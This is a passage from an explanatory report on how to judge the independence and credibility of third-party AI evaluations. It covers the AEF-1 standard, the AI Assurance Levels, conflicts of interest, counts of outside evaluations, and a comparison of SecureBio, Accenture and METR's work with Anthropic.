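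Individual evaluators would need certification too. Kalkar and colleagues borrow an idea from forensic laboratories, which give their staff test cases with known answers, sometimes hidden among ordinary work. For AI evaluators, the test cases could be models with planted faults, which a fund could also use to reward accuracy. This would measure skill much better than the 500-word description that California asks of auditors, but someone would have to keep building new test cases as models change.

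In a dispute over evidence, an arbitration authority could either order the company to hand it over or accept an alternative that the company proposed. A panel of other IVOs would examine any findings that a company disputed. An evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding information.

The full plan would be cumbersome because it would take about six new or expanded institutions, each needing staff who understand AI evaluation, to supervise a few dozen evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement in which a single nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could revoke accreditation and the government would approve its standards. A single body would be easier to staff, but the industry could also capture it more easily.

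Lawmakers could start by creating the arbitration authority. The European code and the Illinois law both provide for evaluator access, but neither gives evaluators a body to appeal to when a developer refuses a request. The authority could begin with a small staff and the vague standards that already exist, and its decisions would gradually define "appropriate" and "reasonably necessary".

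## Judging whether an evaluation was independent

Illinois won't require audits until 2028 and California won't register auditors until 2029, so for now readers have to judge an evaluation's independence mostly from what the evaluator and the developer disclose. They can use two voluntary frameworks, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for a credible outside evaluation, and the AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can justify. An evaluation can meet AEF-1 and still justify little confidence, because an evaluator can be free of the developer's control but see very little of the company.

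### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, issued the first version of the AEF-1 standard in 2025. Its lead author, Conrad Stosz, chairs the forum and works at Transluce. METR staff and SecureBio also helped develop the standard, so evaluators largely wrote the rules for judging their own work. SecureBio has published an account of how it meets each of the standard's five main requirements, which helps readers know what to look for.

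An independent evaluation first requires enough access and resources. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended questions to the model, and should ideally see its internals. They also need enough time and computing power to explore and repeat tests. SecureBio tests versions as close as possible to the one customers will get, with the same tools and safeguards, and also asks for versions without filters or safety training.

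To show that the evaluation met this requirement, the report should name the model versions and settings, give the dates of access, and list anything important that the developer refused. "We tested the model before release" is too vague, because the evaluator may have had an early checkpoint with the filters on. The report should also explain how any limits on access or time affect the conclusion. SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra model, so finding a danger would be good evidence that the danger exists, but finding none would be weak evidence of safety.

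AEF-1 also requires evaluators to limit conflicts of interest. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, note that it covers recusal and pay that depends on the findings. The evaluation report should state who paid and whether the amount depended on the result. Even if nobody paid, it should disclose the evaluator's other business with the developer, shareholdings, free use of models, and staff members' past or prospective jobs.

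Analytic autonomy means that the evaluator chooses the methods, interprets the results and writes the conclusions. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential information. Many reports mention an advance review, but "the developer reviewed this report" could mean that the developer corrected a typo or that it had a veto. Readers need to know what the developer could change and, preferably, what it did change.

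They also need to know who designed the tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) lists confirming developers' safety claims as one use of outside assessments. This is useful, but an evaluator who only confirms a developer's result may repeat the developer's choice of what to measure.

Transparency about methods is the easiest requirement to check. SecureBio discloses which tests it ran, the software, tools and settings it used, and the results. It has also promised to identify which of its tests it keeps private, shares with collaborators or makes public, so that readers can judge whether a developer could have trained on them. Canada's AI safety institute, in guidance published by ISED, recommends that evaluators explain why they developed a test, which risk it concerns and where the results apply. Without that explanation, a reader might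 take a good score on virology questions as evidence about every biological danger.

Where the results appear also matters. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's when disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. If an outside evaluator's results appear only in the developer's system card, readers can't tell what the evaluator would have added.

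The last requirement is that a report should describe what kinds of sensitive information were removed, who decided to remove them, and whether the removals materially affect its conclusions. SecureBio withholds protected intellectual property and material that could help someone cause harm, but it does not allow developers to hide poor performance. It also indicates whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. The public summary of the monitoring pilot at OpenAI falls short of this requirement because METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions.

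A report that fails a requirement can still be partly reliable. If the developer could edit the text, the critical passages are more credible than the reassuring ones, because the developer had no reason to add criticism of itself. METR's published criticism of Anthropic's staff survey is better evidence of METR's autonomy than any declaration. A lack of criticism is much weaker evidence that an evaluator wasn't independent, because the model may have done well.

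### Is AEF-1 strict enough?

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that evaluators can comply with AEF-1 and still be captured. The article describes an invented evaluator, Andy, who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation group. Their father invested in the company, and his charity funds the group. While Andy is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

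Bak-Coleman identifies five weaknesses in the standard:

- Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
- Evaluators have to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid a competitor to control them.
- It is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues.
- It can't stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation.
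- An evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

The forum could fix the first two with a few extra sentences, as California's law on AI auditors does for recent jobs. Pressure over future access is much harder to remove because it comes from the developer's power to choose its next evaluator, which no disclosure by the evaluator can change.

An earlier article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), finds that some people have held roles at more than one of the forum's members. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. The chief executive of another member, Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

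Such ties don't show that anyone softened a finding. They matter more when two members of the forum reach the same conclusion, because readers may count these as two independent opinions. If the organizations share donors, advisers and ideas about which risks matter, their agreement is weaker evidence that the conclusion is right. Readers can give more weight to agreement between groups that have little in common, such as a nonprofit and a government institute, if each ran its own tests.

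Adan and colleagues criticize the AEF-1 standard because organizations that already had the necessary resources did most of the drafting, so it may contain assumptions that don't hold for poorer evaluators. Of the eight African evaluations they could compare with the standard, none documented all its minimum conditions for the African participants. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would.

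The two evaluations that came closest, by the Ugandan company Sunbird AI and the South African SAfriSenti team, lacked money rather than a developer's permission. Readers should treat these two kinds of failure differently. An evaluator who could afford only a small test may have missed something, but there is no reason to suspect that the developer influenced the result.

### The AI Assurance Levels

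AEF-1 doesn't provide a scale for how much a reader should believe. The AI Assurance Levels do, at least roughly. Brundage and colleagues proposed them in January 2026 for audits covering misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The evidence an auditor needs grows with the level:

- At Level 1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. This was the best existing practice in January, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all leading developers.
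- Level 2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Auditors also examine risks across the company. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- At Levels 3 and 4, neither of them feasible in January, auditors take still less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At Level 4, they have enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company.

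Suppose a company claims that no employee can copy a model's weights without a colleague's approval. A Level 1 auditor might read the policy and question the security team. A Level 2 auditor might inspect the access logs and ask engineers privately whether they ever get around the rule. A Level 4 auditor would have to consider that the company might have edited the logs, so they would need records its staff could not alter.

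According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a Level 2 audit would reveal negligence, differences between a company's policies and its behavior, and cherry-picked results. A Level 1 audit could miss these fairly ordinary failures. A reassuring Level 1 report is therefore evidence about the system the auditors examined, but it doesn't show that the company is free of such failures.

Readers should also check an evaluation's date. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and those conclusions to lapse when the conditions change. Under such a rule, readers would have been warned in October that part of the summary of OpenAI's monitoring pilot was already out of date.

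The levels also involve conflicts of interest. AVERI, the institute that led the work, had raised $7.5 million by its launch, including donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. METR's current rules would exclude those donations. AVERI doesn't plan to perform audits itself, which reduces the problem, but several co-authors work for evaluators that might. One of them, Stosz, helped write both yardsticks.

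An evaluator with complete freedom and full access can still get the wrong answer, because neither guarantees that a test measures what it should. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to systems of several interacting agents, because these systems have more sources of variation.

### How much outside evaluation takes place

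Nobody has a complete count of outside evaluations, partly because companies don't have to announce them. Several studies measure parts of the field.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published at model release with 183 sources of post-release evaluations, on subjects including bias, privacy, environmental impact and labor. Developers' reporting was sparse and had declined on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously, but they couldn't replace developers' reporting on matters such as the origin of training data or the cost of training.

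This fits the limits of public access, since anyone can test a chatbot for bias but only the company knows what it spent on training. The study could count only published work, and it doesn't measure testing for dangerous abilities such as hacking.

The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, covered 30 AI agent products and found no information about third-party testing for 23 of them. Some of the companies behind those 23 products may have commissioned tests without disclosing them, but their customers had no way to know.

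Laws don't demand much more. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions. Ninety provided for self-assessment and 30 allowed an independent third party, with some offering a choice between the two, so at most 22% provided for outside evaluation. The stronger examples came from financial supervision and data protection. The United Arab Emirates' central bank, for instance, calls for qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers every year. Tests of how much an AI model adds to what a user could already do appeared only twice, in the EU code of practice and in UK AISI's approach to evaluations. These figures count provisions, so they don't show how many evaluations took place.

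Adan and colleagues studied who has the means to evaluate AI. They searched for African projects from November 2022 to December 2025, found more than 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 and kept 12. Three researchers classified each project separately, then settled disagreements by discussion. Only Sunbird and SAfriSenti were highly independent, and all 12 depended on resources that would run out. None documented access to a closed model's internals or to any model before its release, so their evidence came too late to affect release decisions.

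A shortage of computers explains only part of this. One study tested AI on fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries and needed just one consumer-grade graphics card. African staff collected the images, but researchers elsewhere designed the evaluation and analyzed the results. More hardware at the hospitals would not have changed who made those decisions.

The paper's review of joint tests by government institutes found a similar division of work among mostly rich countries. It covered ten institutes and three exercises, and the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Canada, like Kenya, had no documented role in running them, and because Canada is wealthy, money alone can't explain the difference. In the exercise on AI agents, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, although the records don't show that the division of work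 caused the errors.

These findings come from public documents on a small sample. "Not documented" may mean only that nobody wrote it down, and Canada may have preferred its role. Readers can still use the study to ask of any joint evaluation whether each participant could have rerun the test without the others.

Even well-funded evaluators may need legal help. METR used a law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), to help structure and negotiate its agreements with the four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*. A university team that wants comparable terms may have nobody to negotiate for it.

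### Three engagements compared

The table rates three outside evaluators of Anthropic on both measures: SecureBio, in its review of the biological section of the August 2026 risk report; Accenture, which Anthropic pays for its work; and METR, which has its own funding for its embedded team. The assurance levels are rough estimates based on the public descriptions.

| What to judge | SecureBio | Accenture | METR |
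|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Non-public data, follow-up questions | Embedded, details unclear | Close to an employee's |
| Main income | Grants, licenses, some fees | Consulting and services | Donations |
| Other interests | Could gain more access later | Promotes and uses Claude | Free model use, social ties |
| Control of publication | Needs Anthropic's approval | Unclear | METR decides |
| Redactions | Anthropic can block publication | Unclear | Narrow, METR may object |
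| Likely assurance level | 1 | Too early to judge | Between 1 and 2 |

Anthropic's right of approval conflicts with AEF-1's requirement of autonomy, even though SecureBio knows the subject well and its review could contain excellent criticism. SecureBio states that it controls the analysis and writing of its public reports and that developers can't redact unfavorable findings. Both statements could be true even if Anthropic blocked a report's publication entirely. SecureBio applies its principles to every "model assessment", but a review of a company's risk report may not count as one. SecureBio could clear this up by stating whether it considers this review compliant with AEF-1.

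Accenture is the hardest to judge because little is known about the terms of its work. Readers would have good reason to take a severe report from Accenture seriously, since publishing it would go against the company's commercial interests. A favorable report would deserve little weight unless Accenture disclosed its access, its right to publish and how it separates its evaluators from its consultants.

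METR's arrangement comes closest to satisfying AEF-1. Its access to internal systems also partly fits the description of Level 2, though it covers only some of the risks a full audit would. Even narrow redaction rights can let a developer remove a great deal if the evidence is mostly trade secrets, as METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research showed. METR did most of the work on that assessment before the October agreement, so it is too early to know how well the new terms will work when METR finds something Anthropic badly wants to keep private.

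In its public letter of September 18, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum says developers should admit several organizations with different expertise and let them disclose where they disagree with one another or with company staff. Whether a developer does this is a useful test for arrangements like these. Anthropic has admitted several, but METR and SecureBio mostly examine different subjects. They will rarely have a chance to disagree about the same evidence unless Anthropic lets them review some of each other's work.

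### What readers can't find out

Even a report that meets every requirement of AEF-1 leaves out the evaluations nobody published. Suppose outsiders carry out 20 evaluations and find serious problems in eight. If developers approve publication of all 12 reassuring reports but only two of the critical ones, 86% of the 14 published reports are reassuring, compared with 60% of all 20 evaluations. A reader could carefully check every published report, find them all accurate, and still get the wrong impression of the field.

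Readers also can't see which findings an evaluator dropped or softened before publication. Even the evaluator may not know whether it changed a draft because the developer was right or because it hoped to be invited back.

Evaluators may not know what they failed to see. A company can answer every question completely but never mention a relevant incident that nobody thought to ask about, and the evaluator can still honestly report that it received everything it requested. Only a Level 4 audit could rule out this kind of deception.

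Better disclosure would solve at least the problem of missing reports. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally published clinical trials only if researchers registered them before enrolling patients, which makes unwelcome results harder to hide. Evaluators and developers could register each engagement before it starts, with its scope and expected publication date. If the model were still secret, the entry could leave out the model's name until release. Readers would then know that an evaluation had taken place and could ask what happened to the report.
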